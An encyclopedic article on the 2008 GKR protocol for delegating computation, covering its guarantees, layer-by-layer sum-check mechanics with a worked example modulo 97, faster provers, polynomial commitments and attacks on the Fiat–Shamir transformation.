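# Guy Rothblum and the GKR Protocol ("Interactive Proofs for Muggles")

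## What the 2008 theorem guarantees

The GKR protocol lets a weak computer check a long computation done by a powerful, untrusted computer, and checking takes the weak computer far less time than repeating the work would. The protocol is named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, who introduced it in 2008. It belongs to the theory of interactive proofs, an area shared by complexity theory and cryptography. Several working systems for checking computations follow its design.

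Theorists call the underlying problem the delegation of computation. A client sends a task to a server that it has no reason to trust, and it lacks the resources to redo the work itself. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) gives two examples. The first is volunteer computing, in which a project such as SETI@home splits a huge job (scanning radio-telescope recordings for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence) among personal computers around the world. A malicious volunteer can report that a stretch of recording contains nothing of interest without having looked. A project could give each task to several volunteers and assume that most of them answer correctly, but Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum wanted a method that needs no such assumption. The second example is a weak device, a sensor that has to check the digital signature on an access card. It lacks the time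 and memory for the arithmetic, so it asks a remote mainframe to do it over a line that an attacker may control.

Goldwasser, of MIT and the Weizmann Institute, had helped define interactive proofs in the 1980s. Kalai was at Georgia Tech and did most of her work on the result while visiting Microsoft Research. Rothblum was a graduate student at MIT. They presented the result in May 2008 at STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science. The journal version, *Delegating Computation*, appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2015.

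### Merlin and the muggle

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover does a computation and claims a result, and a weak verifier checks it. The two exchange messages, with the verifier using random coin tosses to choose its own, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. Completeness is the probability that the verifier accepts a true claim from a prover that follows the protocol. Soundness is an upper limit on the probability that the verifier accepts a false claim. This limit must hold for every strategy a cheating prover might use, including those that adapt to the verifier's messages.

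The coin tosses are essential. Kalai (2018) points out in *Delegating Computation via No-Signaling Strategies* that without them, the prover could predict every question and send the whole conversation as one document, so the interaction would add nothing to an ordinary written proof.

Before 2008, researchers mostly studied how much a verifier could check and paid little attention to how much work the prover had to do. In the best-known result of that period, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, and then Shamir, showed that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that uses a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. ("Polynomial" here means that the time or memory grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, the usual theoretical standard for a feasible computation.) Kalai puts the honest prover's running time in their protocols at about 2 to the power M²,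 where M is the memory the computation uses. Nearly every natural computation of T steps needs at least log T bits of memory, so even at that minimum the prover needs about T to the power log T steps. For a computation of a million steps, that is roughly 10 to the power 120.

Nobody minded that the prover was inefficient, because the statements of interest were intractable anyway. In one common form of interactive proof, the prover is even called Merlin, after the wizard. Cryptographers also worked with efficient provers, but they usually gave the prover a secret, such as the factors of a large number, that made an otherwise hard proof easy. A server that receives its input from somebody else has no such secret.

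The 2008 paper is subtitled *Interactive Proofs for Muggles* because its honest prover runs in polynomial time. In J. K. Rowling's novels, a muggle is a person without magical powers. The time limit applies only to the honest prover, and the protocol's guarantee against cheating holds even if a dishonest prover has unlimited computing power.

Goldwasser and her co-authors note that if the prover runs in polynomial time, a polynomial-time verifier could do the computation alone, which seems to make the prover unnecessary. The question is therefore only interesting if verification takes much less time than the computation. Later authors call an interactive proof doubly efficient if the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster than the computation itself.

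### The bounds

The theorem uses two measures of a computation written as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates arranged in layers, where each gate combines two values from the layer before it. The size S is the number of gates, and the depth d is the number of layers. Size corresponds to the total work, and depth to the time the work would take with unlimited processors running in parallel. For example, adding up a million numbers takes 999,999 additions in any order. Keeping a running total takes 999,999 layers, because each addition has to wait for the one before. Adding the numbers in pairs, then the sums in pairs, and so on, takes only 20 layers.

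In the full version, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017), *Delegating Computation*, the main theorem covers any yes-or-no question that circuits of size S and depth d can answer on inputs of length n, provided that a short program can generate those circuits with very little memory (so that the verifier need not read them). Every such question has an interactive proof with these properties, where poly(x) stands for some fixed power of x and polylog(x) for some fixed power of its logarithm:

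- The honest prover runs in time poly(S).
- The verifier runs in time n·poly(d, log S) and needs memory proportional to log S.
- The two parties exchange d·polylog(S) bits.
- The verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover, and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, whatever the prover does.

Repeating the protocol strengthens its soundness of 1/2. If the verifier runs it 40 times with fresh coins and accepts only when every run succeeds, it accepts a false claim with probability below one in a trillion, and the work grows by a factor of 40. This probability is over the verifier's own coins, and the bound holds for each false claim separately, so a cheating server cannot improve its odds by looking for an input on which the check is weak.

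The verifier's running time depends on the circuit's size S only through log S. Squaring the number of gates at the same depth doubles log S. The 2008 conference paper gave a slightly better bound, (n + d)·polylog(S), in which the depth adds to the time needed to read the input instead of multiplying it. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) restates the result in essentially this form.

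The gain is largest for problems in NC, the class with circuits of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth, which many processors working together can solve very fast. For these problems (again assuming circuits that a small program can generate), the verifier's time is n·polylog(n), hardly more than it takes to read the input, and the messages total only polylog(n) bits. For example, the schoolbook product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes about two billion additions and multiplications, in about eleven layers, while the two matrices and the claimed answer together contain three million numbers. The verifier's work grows with the number of matrix entries, while the prover's grows with the number of operations. How much of that gap remains in practice depends on logarithmic factors and constants that the asymptotic theorem doesn't specify.

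### Proofs and arguments

Other researchers had achieved fast verification before 2008 for a much wider range of computations than GKR covers. GKR differs from their work in the kind of cheating it rules out.

*Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) imagines a single reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" with unreliable hardware and software. The solver writes out its computation as a long string in a special encoding, and the checker reads a few randomly chosen positions. If the input is also in a suitable error-correcting code, the check takes time polylogarithmic in the length of the computation. The string must be fixed before the checker picks its positions, because a program that produces the entries on demand could adapt each answer to the earlier questions. To address this, Babai and colleagues proposed putting a randomly chosen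 question to a separate replica of the program and comparing the two answers. That is reasonable for software running on the checker's own premises. But a remote client can't stop a server from changing the string, or two servers from communicating, unless it downloads the whole string, which is at least as long as the computation.

In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to use cryptography to stop the prover from changing the string. The prover compresses the string with a hash function into a short fingerprint, sends the fingerprint first, and only then reveals the entries that the verifier asks for. This takes four messages and works, regardless of depth, for every computation in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. But it assumes that the prover cannot find two different strings with the same fingerprint. Such pairs exist because the fingerprint is shorter than the string,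 and a prover with enough computing power could find one and change its answers after seeing the questions.

Micali (2000), in *Computationally Sound Proofs*, also removed the interaction, so that the prover can write a short certificate for any computation and anybody can check it. He wrote that false statements may have certificates, but that these are "practically impossible to find". His proof treats the hash function as a random oracle, an ideal random function that all parties can consult. Kalai notes that this idealization can fail, since cryptographers have constructed schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with any real hash function.

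Systems like Kilian's and Micali's are arguments, meaning they are sound only against provers with limited computing power, usually under a cryptographic assumption. GKR is a proof in the strict sense. It is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power, so no advance in algorithms or hardware can make cheating easier. But GKR is less general, since arguments like Kilian's and Micali's handle long sequential computations as well as parallel ones.

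### Depth and the ways around it

The GKR verifier does some work for every layer of the circuit. A circuit with S gates in d layers has S/d gates per layer on average, and the verifier can save at most about that factor. The saving is enormous for a broad, shallow circuit but disappears for a narrow, deep one. For example, suppose a program passes over a large file many times and updates a small running state at every entry, where each update depends on the last. Its natural circuit has about as many layers as the program has steps, so checking it with GKR would take as much work as running it. The verifier can still save memory in such cases. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that every polynomial-time computation has an interactive proof whose verifier needs only logarithmic memory, which settled an open question, but they bound that verifier's running time only by a polynomial.

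A second practical drawback is the number of messages, which also grows with the depth. In *Probabilistically Checkable Arguments*, Kalai and Raz reduced the exchange to one question and one answer. Their transformation applies to any interactive proof in which the verifier's messages are just random coins, as they are in GKR. The verifier sends all its coins at once, hidden inside queries of a private information retrieval scheme, a cryptographic tool for looking up a database entry without revealing which one. For each round, the prover prepares a database of its replies to every possible message and answers the hidden query from it. These databases would be impossibly large in most protocols, but in GKR each reply depends on only about log S of the verifier's preceding bits, so they stay polynomial in size and the prover still runs in polynomial time. Because the coins are hidden cryptographically,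 the result is an argument, which is sound only against provers that cannot break the retrieval scheme. The verifier's running time still grows with the depth.

Kalai, Raz and Ron Rothblum (a different person from Guy Rothblum) also used cryptography to remove the dependence on depth. They started from proofs with several provers who cannot communicate, a model in which a verifier can check any computation by cross-examining the provers. To use a single server instead, the verifier encrypts each question under its own key, and the server computes each answer without decrypting anything. This method is not secure in general, although researchers had long suspected it was, because the server cannot read one question while answering another. The server can still correlate its answers in ways that isolated provers could not, without leaking information from one question to another. Physicists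 know such no-signaling strategies from the study of quantum entanglement.

Kalai, Raz and Ron Rothblum therefore built multi-prover proofs that stay sound against no-signaling strategies. Their *Delegation for Bounded Space* first gave a one-round argument whose verifier's running time grows with the memory of the computation. *How to Delegate Computations* (2013) then covered every computation of t steps, whatever its depth or memory, with a prover that runs in time poly(t) and a verifier that runs in time n·polylog(t). The researchers assume a private information retrieval scheme that resists attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. Third parties cannot check the answer, because checking it requires the verifier's secret keys.

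Without cryptographic assumptions, interactive proofs have a hard limit that depends on the memory a computation needs, not on its depth. If the messages and the verifier's work stay below some bound B, then a computer with memory poly(B) can decide the same question without a prover. A computation that needs a lot of memory therefore has no interactive proof with short messages and little work for the verifier. This limit does not rule out such proofs for computations with many steps and little memory. GKR can in principle handle these by converting the program into a shallow circuit, but the conversion raises the honest prover's time to about 2 to the power M for a memory of M bits.

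*Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum, 2020; first presented in 2016) restored a polynomial-time prover. Its theorem covers polynomial-time computations whose memory M is at most a small fixed power of the input length n. For any constant δ > 0, the verifier's running time is the sum of a term nearly linear in n and a term poly(M)·n^δ, and the number of rounds is constant. Soundness is again unconditional.

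The construction starts with a method for verifying short computations and repeatedly extends it to longer ones. For a computation k times longer than the current method can handle, the prover sends k − 1 intermediate states of the machine, which divide the computation into k pieces. Reingold and colleagues verify all k pieces together, with much less than k times the work of verifying one. Checking each piece separately would take too much work, and checking a random few could miss a single false piece. To verify the pieces together, they introduced unambiguous interactive proofs, in which a prover that departs from the prescribed messages will probably fail even when its claim is true.

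When Kalai surveyed the field in 2018, it was an open problem whether this could be done for every computation, with a verifier whose running time is proportional to the memory used and a prover whose running time is polynomial in the computation's. In 2025, Berger, Kalai and colleagues published the first improvement in almost ten years. It applies to computations that use polynomial memory and run for somewhat longer than polynomial time, and it extends how long they can run while a polynomial-time verifier can still check them. The 2016 method handled running times up to n to the power (log n)^δ, for a constant δ far below 1/2. The new one reaches n to a power of order √(log n / log log n), which is close to what δ = 1/2 would give but still far short of the exponential running times that polynomial memory allows.

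## How the protocol works, layer by layer

The GKR protocol works backward through a circuit, from the output at layer 0 to the input at layer d. Each gate in layer i combines two values from layer i + 1. At each layer, the verifier holds a single claim about that layer's values, and a short exchange with the prover turns it into a claim about the next layer. The verifier never computes a layer's values itself. After the last exchange, the remaining claim is only about the input, which the verifier has, so it can check the claim alone.

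The simplest version of this idea fails because the number of values to check doubles at every layer. The verifier asks for the two values that feed the output gate, checks that they combine to the claimed output, then asks for the four values behind those two, and so on. Jin (2024), in *Doubly Efficient Proof Systems*, considers following only one of the two values, chosen at random. That takes little work, but a prover may need to lie about only one gate per layer. The verifier would then catch the lie only if it picked the right branch at every layer, which has a probability of about 1 in 2^d.

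GKR also follows one random value per layer, but it first extends each layer's values to a much larger set of points, so that one false gate value changes the values at almost all of them.

### Polynomials over a finite field

The points come from a finite field, a finite set of numbers with exact addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The integers modulo a prime are the simplest example. Modulo 97, the numbers run from 0 to 96 and arithmetic wraps around, so 60 + 50 = 13. Division also works. For example, 1/9 is 54 because 9·54 = 486, which is one more than a multiple of 97. Logic gates can be written in this arithmetic with 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "x and y" becomes x·y and "not x" becomes 1 − x.

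For example, a layer of two gates with the values 2 and 12 can be encoded as the polynomial W(x) = 2 + 10x over a field of 97 elements. The polynomial gives the gates' values at x = 0 and x = 1, and it is also defined at the other 95 elements. If the second gate's value were 13, the polynomial would be 2 + 11x, which agrees with the original only at x = 0. A verifier that checked one of the two gates at random would miss the change half the time, but one that checked a random point of the polynomial would miss it with probability 1/97.

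In a layer of 2^s gates, each gate has a label of s bits, and each bit becomes a variable. Exactly one polynomial has degree at most one in each variable and equals each gate's value at that gate's label. This polynomial is the layer's multilinear extension, written Ṽ_i for layer i. The 2008 protocol uses a more general low-degree extension, with labels in a larger alphabet and a higher degree in each variable. Thaler (2013) describes and implements the simpler multilinear form in *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation*.

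The protocol's soundness depends on the fact that two different polynomials in one variable, of degree at most k, agree at no more than k points. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to several variables by showing that two different polynomials of total degree at most D agree at a random point with probability at most D/|F|, where |F| is the number of elements in the field. The multilinear extension of a layer with 2^20 gates (about a million) has 20 variables, so its total degree is at most 20. If the field has about 2^61 elements and one gate's value changes, the extension keeps its old value at no more than about 20 in every 2^61 points.

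The verifier cannot compute these values, because each depends on every gate in the layer. The prover has to supply them and may send false ones, so the protocol requires it to justify each value through a claim about the next layer.

### One identity for each layer

Two functions describe how layer i depends on layer i + 1. The function add_i(z, b, c) is 1 if gate z in layer i adds the values of gates b and c in layer i + 1, and 0 otherwise. The function mult_i does the same for multiplication. Together they make up the wiring predicate, which depends only on the circuit, not on its input.

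Like the gate values, these functions have multilinear extensions. With add_i and mult_i now standing for those extensions, the following identity connects neighboring layers:

Ṽ_i(z) = Σ_{b,c} [add_i(z,b,c)·(Ṽ_{i+1}(b) + Ṽ_{i+1}(c)) + mult_i(z,b,c)·Ṽ_{i+1}(b)·Ṽ_{i+1}(c)]

The sum runs over all pairs of gate labels b and c in layer i + 1. If z is the label of an actual gate, every term is zero except the one for the two gates that feed it, so the identity reduces to that gate's computation. The identity also holds at every other point z of the field, because both sides have degree at most one in each coordinate of z and agree at all gate labels, and only one such polynomial exists.

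The 2008 paper's version also sums over the gates of layer i, with a factor that picks out the right combination of them. This lets the identity hold even when the wiring polynomials have a higher degree, as they do in part of that construction. The shorter form comes from a later note by Thaler, according to *The GKR Protocol*, an online tutorial.

A claim about one point of layer i is now a claim about a sum over layer i + 1. If that layer has 2^20 gates, the sum has 2^40 terms, far too many for the verifier to add up.

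### Sum-check, and two claims into one

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised for the older interactive proofs, checks such sums one variable at a time. Suppose the prover claims that a polynomial f in v variables sums to H over all combinations of 0s and 1s. In the first round, the prover sums f over every variable except the first and sends the result, a polynomial g₁ in the first variable. The verifier checks that the degree of g₁ is within the expected bound and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. Then it draws a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover.

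The prover now claims that f, with its first variable fixed at r₁, sums to g₁(r₁) over the remaining variables. This sum has half as many terms as the previous one. The next round does the same with the second variable, and so on, so a sum of 2^40 terms takes 40 rounds. After v rounds, the only claim left to check is the value of f at a single random point (r₁, …, r_v).

The verifier has to check this last value against the real f. Otherwise, as Wang (2025) points out in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing*, a prover could run the whole exchange with a different polynomial and pass every earlier check.

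In GKR, the random point consists of two points in layer i + 1, b* and c*. To evaluate f there, the verifier needs the wiring predicate at (z, b*, c*) and the values Ṽ_{i+1}(b*) and Ṽ_{i+1}(c*). It can obtain the wiring predicate without the prover's gate values, but it cannot compute the other two values. The prover states them, and the verifier checks that they fit the outcome of the sum-check. This turns one claim about layer i into two claims about layer i + 1. If each claim produced two more, the number of claims would double at every layer, as in the simple version.

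To prevent this, the protocol uses the line ℓ(t) = b* + t·(c* − b*), which passes through b* at t = 0 and c* at t = 1. The prover sends a polynomial q(t) that is supposed to equal Ṽ_{i+1}(ℓ(t)). The verifier checks that q(0) and q(1) match the two stated values, picks a random t, and carries forward the single claim that Ṽ_{i+1}(ℓ(t)) = q(t). If either stated value is false, q differs from the true polynomial and agrees with it at only a few values of t.

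The verifier can now discard everything about layer i, which is why it needs so little memory. The prover handles only the relation between two neighboring layers at a time, whereas earlier protocols turned an entire computation into one algebraic expression. Goldwasser and colleagues attribute the prover's polynomial running time to this difference.

### An example modulo 97

An example circuit computes 1·2 + 3·4 = 14, with all arithmetic modulo 97. Its input layer holds 1, 2, 3 and 4. The two multiplication gates in the middle layer output 2 and 12, and the output gate adds these values.

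The middle layer's extension is W(x) = 2 + 10x. The output gate adds the values of gates 0 and 1, so its wiring predicate is (1 − b)·c, which equals 1 at b = 0, c = 1 and 0 at the other three pairs of labels. The prover claims that (1 − b)·c·(W(b) + W(c)) sums to 14 over all four pairs.

In the first round, the prover sums over c and sends g(b) = (1 − b)(14 + 10b). The verifier computes g(0) + g(1) = 14 + 0, which matches the claim. It draws the challenge b = 5 and finds g(5) = −256 = 35. In the second round, the prover sends h(c) = −4c(54 + 10c), and the verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = 35. It draws c = 3 and finds h(3) = 59.

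The prover then states that W(5) = 52 and W(3) = 32. The verifier evaluates the wiring predicate at these points, getting (1 − 5)·3 = −12, and confirms that −12·(52 + 32) = 59. The line through 5 and 3 is ℓ(t) = 5 − 2t, and the prover sends q(t) = 52 − 20t as the values of W along it. The verifier confirms that q(0) = 52 and q(1) = 32, then picks t = 4 at random. This reduces the two claims to one, that W(94) = 69.

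The claim at point 94 is about a weighted combination of the two gates' values, (1 − 94)·2 + 94·12, and the prover now has to justify it from the inputs. Input labels have two bits, so b and c have two coordinates each and the second sum-check takes four rounds. Another line then reduces the claims at b and c to one claim about the input's extension, V(x₁, x₂) = 1 + 2x₁ + x₂, which equals 1, 2, 3 and 4 at the four labels. If the final point is (70, 80), the verifier computes 1 + 140 + 80 = 221 ≡ 27 (mod 97) on its own and accepts only if the prover's last claim was also 27.

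### A prover that claims 15

Suppose the prover claims an output of 15. If it sends the true g(b), the verifier sees that g(0) + g(1) is 14 and rejects. So the prover has to send some other polynomial, for example g(b) + b, which passes because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 15. Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree at no more than two points, so the random challenge hits a point of agreement with probability at most 2/97. Otherwise the prover is left with a new false claim, which it has to defend in the next round. With the same challenges as before, the exchange could go like this:

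| | Honest prover | Prover that claims 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed output | 14 | 15 |
| Claim after b = 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Claim after c = 3 | 59 | 74 |
| Stated values of W(5) and W(3) | 52 and 32 | 52 and 55 |
| Claim after t = 4 | W(94) = 69 | W(94) = 64 |

Every check in the right-hand column succeeds, and the verifier cannot yet tell that the values are false. But the true value of W(94) is 69, so the prover enters the next layer with another false claim. Unless a challenge happens to make one of its claims true, the prover reaches the input with a false claim about V, which the verifier detects by doing the calculation itself.

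Without the degree check, the prover could send a polynomial of degree 96 that equals the true g everywhere except at b = 0, where it is larger by 1. The sum would come to 15, and nearly every challenge would reduce the false claim to a true one.

The prover also must not know a challenge before it commits to the message that the challenge tests. If it knew that b would be 5, it could send g(b) + 43(b − 5). The values at 0 and 1 add up to 15 modulo 97, so the first check passes. At b = 5 the added term is zero, which leaves the true claim 35. The prover can then follow the protocol honestly, and the verifier accepts the false claim of 15. An interactive verifier prevents this by drawing each challenge only after it receives the message. Programs that compute the challenges from a hash of the messages lose this protection in its strict form. LambdaClass' *Interactive Proof Implementation in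 Rust*, a tutorial with code, includes a warning that its hash-based version is open to practical attacks for more general circuits.

### From 97 to 2^61 − 1

The chances of a lucky challenge add up over the rounds. In *ZK Proofs*, Katz bounds the error of a sum-check by the sum of the degrees of all its variables, divided by the size of the field. In the example, the output layer has two rounds of degree 2 and a line of degree 1, which gives 5/97. The next layer has four rounds of degree 2 and a line of degree at most 2, which adds 10/97. A cheating prover could therefore succeed with probability up to 15/97, or about 15 percent, which is far too high for real use.

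A larger field fixes this, such as the integers modulo the prime p = 2^61 − 1. In a circuit of 100 layers with 2^20 gates each (about 105 million gates), each layer takes 40 rounds, 20 for b and 20 for c, so the whole protocol takes about 4,000. (With the extra sum of the 2008 version, it would take about 6,000.) In each layer, the 40 rounds of degree 2 add at most 80/p to the error. The line adds at most 20/p, because a multilinear polynomial in 20 variables has degree at most 20 along it. Over 100 layers, the error is at most 10,000/p, or about 4·10^−15, in a single run.

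The prover's messages are short. A polynomial of degree 2 takes three field elements to describe and one of degree 20 takes 21, so the prover sends about 14,000 elements, or about 110 kilobytes.

If the circuit has many outputs, the prover sends all of them at the start. The verifier evaluates the multilinear extension of the claimed outputs at a random point, which gives it a single starting claim. At the input layer, it evaluates the multilinear extension of the n inputs at one point. Thaler describes two ways to do this. One takes about n steps and memory proportional to n. The other takes about n·log n steps but stores only about log n field elements, and the verifier can do it in a single pass over the input, for example while uploading the data to the prover.

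### Circuits the verifier has no time to read

The verifier also needs the value of the wiring predicate at one random point per layer. In the example this was easy to compute, because (1 − b)·c is a short formula. In general, the calculation has one term for every gate, so it takes as much work as running the circuit.

Regular circuits have short formulas for their wiring. In a binary tree of multiplications, for example, each gate takes its inputs from the two gates whose labels are its own label followed by 0 or by 1. If z is the gate's label and b and c are the labels of its inputs, the polynomial for this wiring is the product of (1 − z_j)(1 − b_j)(1 − c_j) + z_j·b_j·c_j over every bit j of z, times (1 − b′)·c′, where b′ and c′ are the last bits of b and c. For a layer of a million gates, the verifier can evaluate this polynomial with about a hundred multiplications.

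Goldwasser and colleagues show that every computation with logarithmic memory has a shallow circuit whose wiring is simple enough to evaluate directly. A machine with so little memory has only polynomially many configurations, where a configuration records the contents of the memory, the machine's internal state and its reading positions. The circuit first computes a table showing, for every pair of configurations u and v, whether the machine can get from u to v within one step. It then computes the tables for two steps, four, eight and so on, each from the one before. The machine can get from u to v within 2k steps if it can get from u to some configuration w within k steps and from w to v within another k. The final table shows whether the machine gets from its starting configuration to the accepting one.

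Each doubling uses the same pattern of gates. A gate labeled (u, v, w) multiplies the entries for (u, w) and (w, v), so comparing parts of three gates' labels is enough to determine whether they are connected. The verifier turns this comparison into a polynomial of fairly low degree and evaluates it in polylogarithmic time.

The main theorem covers the wider class of log-space uniform circuits. A program with very little memory can generate such a circuit, but its wiring may not follow a convenient formula, and evaluating the wiring predicate could take the verifier nearly as long as running the circuit. Evaluating the predicate or its low-degree extension takes little memory, though, so the verifier asks the prover for the two values it needs per layer, and the prover proves each one with the protocol for logarithmic-memory computations. These additional proofs take little computation because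 their inputs are only about log S bits long. They need no further proofs because the verifier can evaluate the wiring of their circuits itself. Jin notes that Oded Goldreich later found a simpler construction.

Some circuits have no short description, so the verifier has to read the whole circuit at least once. It can do this before it knows the input, because the points at which it needs the wiring predicate depend only on its own random challenges. The verifier can draw all its challenges in advance, evaluate the predicate at those points, however long that takes, and keep only the challenges and the two resulting values per layer. When the input arrives, it runs the protocol as fast as it would for a regular circuit.

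The verifier has to keep this stored data secret, because it contains the challenges, and can use it only once. By the end of a run the prover has seen every challenge, so if the verifier used them again, even on a different input, the prover could cheat like the one that knew in advance that b = 5. Separate preprocessing for every input would take more work than it saves. Thaler describes how to spread this work by verifying many inputs to the same circuit simultaneously. The prover has to send its messages for all of the inputs before it sees the next challenge, so one set of challenges can serve the whole batch.

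## From the theorem to working proof systems

The 2008 theorem guarantees only that the honest prover's running time is some power of the circuit's size S. According to Thaler, a naive implementation needs time proportional to S³ or more, because each message is a sum over every combination of one gate in a layer and two gates in the next. For layers of a million gates, such a sum has 10^18 terms. Researchers made the protocol usable by finding much faster ways to compute the prover's messages, adding cryptographic commitments so that the verifier does not need to hold the whole input, and replacing the verifier's random challenges with hashes. The faster methods do not weaken security, but the commitments and hashes protect only against provers with limited computing power.

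### A faster prover

Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler (2011), in *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs*, cut the prover's time to O(S log S) and built the first implementation of GKR. The wiring predicate makes almost all the terms in the prover's sums zero. With the multilinear extension of the wiring predicate, each gate contributes to exactly one term of each sum, even after random challenges have replaced some of the label bits. The prover can therefore compute each round's message in a single pass over the gates of two neighboring layers, and the number of rounds per layer is proportional to log S.

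One of their tests counted the distinct items in a data stream, with 2^17 (about 131,000) possible items. The circuit had to turn each nonzero item count into a 1 before adding the results. It could do this with multiplications alone, since x^(p−1) = 1 modulo a prime p for every nonzero x. For p = 2^61 − 1 this takes about 120 multiplications per possible item, so the circuit had about 16 million gates. The prover took 552.6 seconds (just over nine minutes), and the verifier's computation took about a hundredth of a second. The prover and verifier exchanged 87.4 kilobytes in 3,730 rounds.

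A program with enough memory could have counted the items in about the time the verifier spent, so in this test the verifier saved memory but not time. It would save time only on problems that take much longer to solve than their input takes to read. Cormode and colleagues also tried gates that compute a 16th power in one step and gates that add any number of values. Together these reduced the exchange to 1,024 rounds, but the prover still needed 441 seconds.

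In *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012), Thaler, Roberts and colleagues moved the prover to a graphics processor (GPU), which made it 40 to 120 times faster. It was still 100 to 500 times slower than an ordinary program for the same problem.

In 2013, Thaler removed the factor log S for circuits with regular wiring, where the labels of a gate's inputs follow from the gate's own label by a simple rule. The prover's sum can then run over one label instead of three. The prover keeps the values in a table and combines them in pairs after each challenge, which halves the table. The work over all rounds is proportional to S + S/2 + S/4 + …, which is less than 2S. Thaler's prover ran 200 to 250 times faster than the 2011 prover and took less than ten times as long as a C++ program that evaluates the same circuit. An ordinary program for counting distinct items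 would be much faster than that C++ program, because it doesn't need 120 multiplications per possible item.

*Libra* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) achieved linear prover time for layered circuits with any wiring. Its prover handles a gate's two inputs, b and c, one after the other. Before the rounds for b, it goes through the gates once and adds up, for each value of b, the contributions of all gates whose first input is b. This gives a table with one entry per value of b, and the prover halves the table after every challenge. It then does the same for c.

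Thaler also designed a protocol specifically for matrix multiplication. Each entry of a product AB is a sum, over k, of A(i, k)·B(k, j). The same identity holds for the multilinear extensions of the matrices at random points, so one short sum-check over k reduces a claim about the whole product to one value of each extension, A's and B's. The prover can compute the product with any algorithm, and then needs only about n² more steps for n-by-n matrices. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, that is a small multiple of a million steps, on top of about two billion for the product itself. Most of the computation in large neural networks is matrix multiplication, so this protocol later became important for proofs about those networks.

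### Commitments to the input

In the last step of GKR, the verifier evaluates the multilinear extension of the input at a random point. It cannot do this if the prover keeps part of the input secret, and it may not want to if the input includes billions of neural network weights. A polynomial commitment solves both problems. Before the first challenge, the prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the input's extension. At the end, it states the extension's value at the random point and proves that the fingerprinted polynomial has that value there. Hacking Distributed's *Libra* (2020) describes Libra as combining GKR for the circuit with a separate scheme for the polynomial.

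KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, is a common commitment scheme. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it for multilinear polynomials in a protocol for transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. A setup procedure picks a secret random point τ, publishes powers or products of its coordinates encoded as points on an elliptic curve, and then erases τ. Anybody can add encoded numbers or multiply them by known constants, but nobody can feasibly decode them. The prover can therefore compute an encoding of f(τ), which is the commitment to f, without knowing τ.

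To prove a value of f, the prover uses division. For example, the polynomial W(x) = 2 + 10x has the value 52 at x = 5, so W(x) − 52 is divisible by x − 5, with quotient 10. If the prover claimed 55 instead, the division would leave a remainder. In general, f(x) − v is divisible by x − r exactly when f(r) = v. The prover sends an encoding of the quotient's value at τ, and the verifier uses the encodings to check that this value times τ − r equals f(τ) − v. A polynomial in several variables needs one quotient per variable. For a table of about a million weights, the commitment takes 48 bytes and the proof of one value takes about a kilobyte. Anyone who kept a copy of τ could forge proofs, so users have to trust the setup.

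In GKR, the prover needs to commit only to the input. When the prover states a value for an intermediate layer, the sum-check for the next layer tests it, and so on down to the input. The input and the circuit determine every other value. Many other proof systems require the prover to commit to the result of every gate. In a circuit of 100 layers with 2^20 gates each, that would be about 105 million values, compared with about one million for GKR. This matters because committing to a value usually takes far more computation than a field multiplication.

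With commitments, the protocol becomes an argument, since a prover with unlimited computing power could open a commitment to a false value. Commitments also do not fully hide a secret input, because the sum-check polynomials are sums of gate values and reveal something about it. Libra masks these polynomials with random ones. Its trusted setup depends only on the input size, so one setup works for every circuit with inputs up to that size.

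### Removing the interaction

With a network delay of 50 milliseconds per round, 3,730 rounds take three minutes. An interactive proof also convinces only the verifier that chose the challenges, since anybody else can't rule out that the two parties agreed on them beforehand. The Fiat–Shamir transformation solves both problems. The prover computes each challenge by hashing the statement, the commitments and all messages so far, and publishes the whole transcript. Anybody can then recompute the hashes and check the proof. The result is a SNARK, a short non-interactive argument, or a zkSNARK if it also hides the private inputs.

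The hash has to cover everything the prover has sent, or the prover could learn a challenge before choosing the message that the challenge is meant to test. Even with a correct hash, a cheating prover can privately try many versions of a message until it gets a convenient challenge, whereas an interactive verifier would notice the first failed attempt. In the 100-layer circuit over the field of 2^61 − 1 elements, each attempt succeeds with probability at most about 20 in 2^61. A cheating prover would need about 10^17 attempts on average, which a large computing cluster can make. Non-interactive systems therefore use larger fields, such as the one Liang and colleagues use, which has about 2^255 elements.

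Security proofs for the transformation treat the hash as a random oracle, as Micali's proof does. Until recently, this idealization was known to fail only for artificial protocols designed to fail. In 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that it also fails for a standard argument built from GKR and polynomial commitments. For any concrete hash function, an attacker who can choose the circuit can produce an accepted proof of a false statement. The attacker can even replace someone else's circuit with one that computes the same function but admits a false proof, so checking what a circuit computes is not enough to rule out the attack.

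The proposed repairs prevent the circuit from computing the hash function that produces the challenges. A designer can limit the depth of the circuits that the system accepts, or choose a hash function too complex for those circuits to evaluate. These measures block the known attack but do not prove security in general. An attacker also has fewer options against a system with one fixed, published circuit than against one that accepts circuits from anyone. The one-round method of Kalai and Raz avoids the Fiat–Shamir transformation by hiding the verifier's random coins inside database queries, but only the verifier that sent the queries can check the answer.

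The attack does not affect the interactive protocol, because no circuit can compute the verifier's coin tosses in advance.

### Hashes and lookups on blockchains

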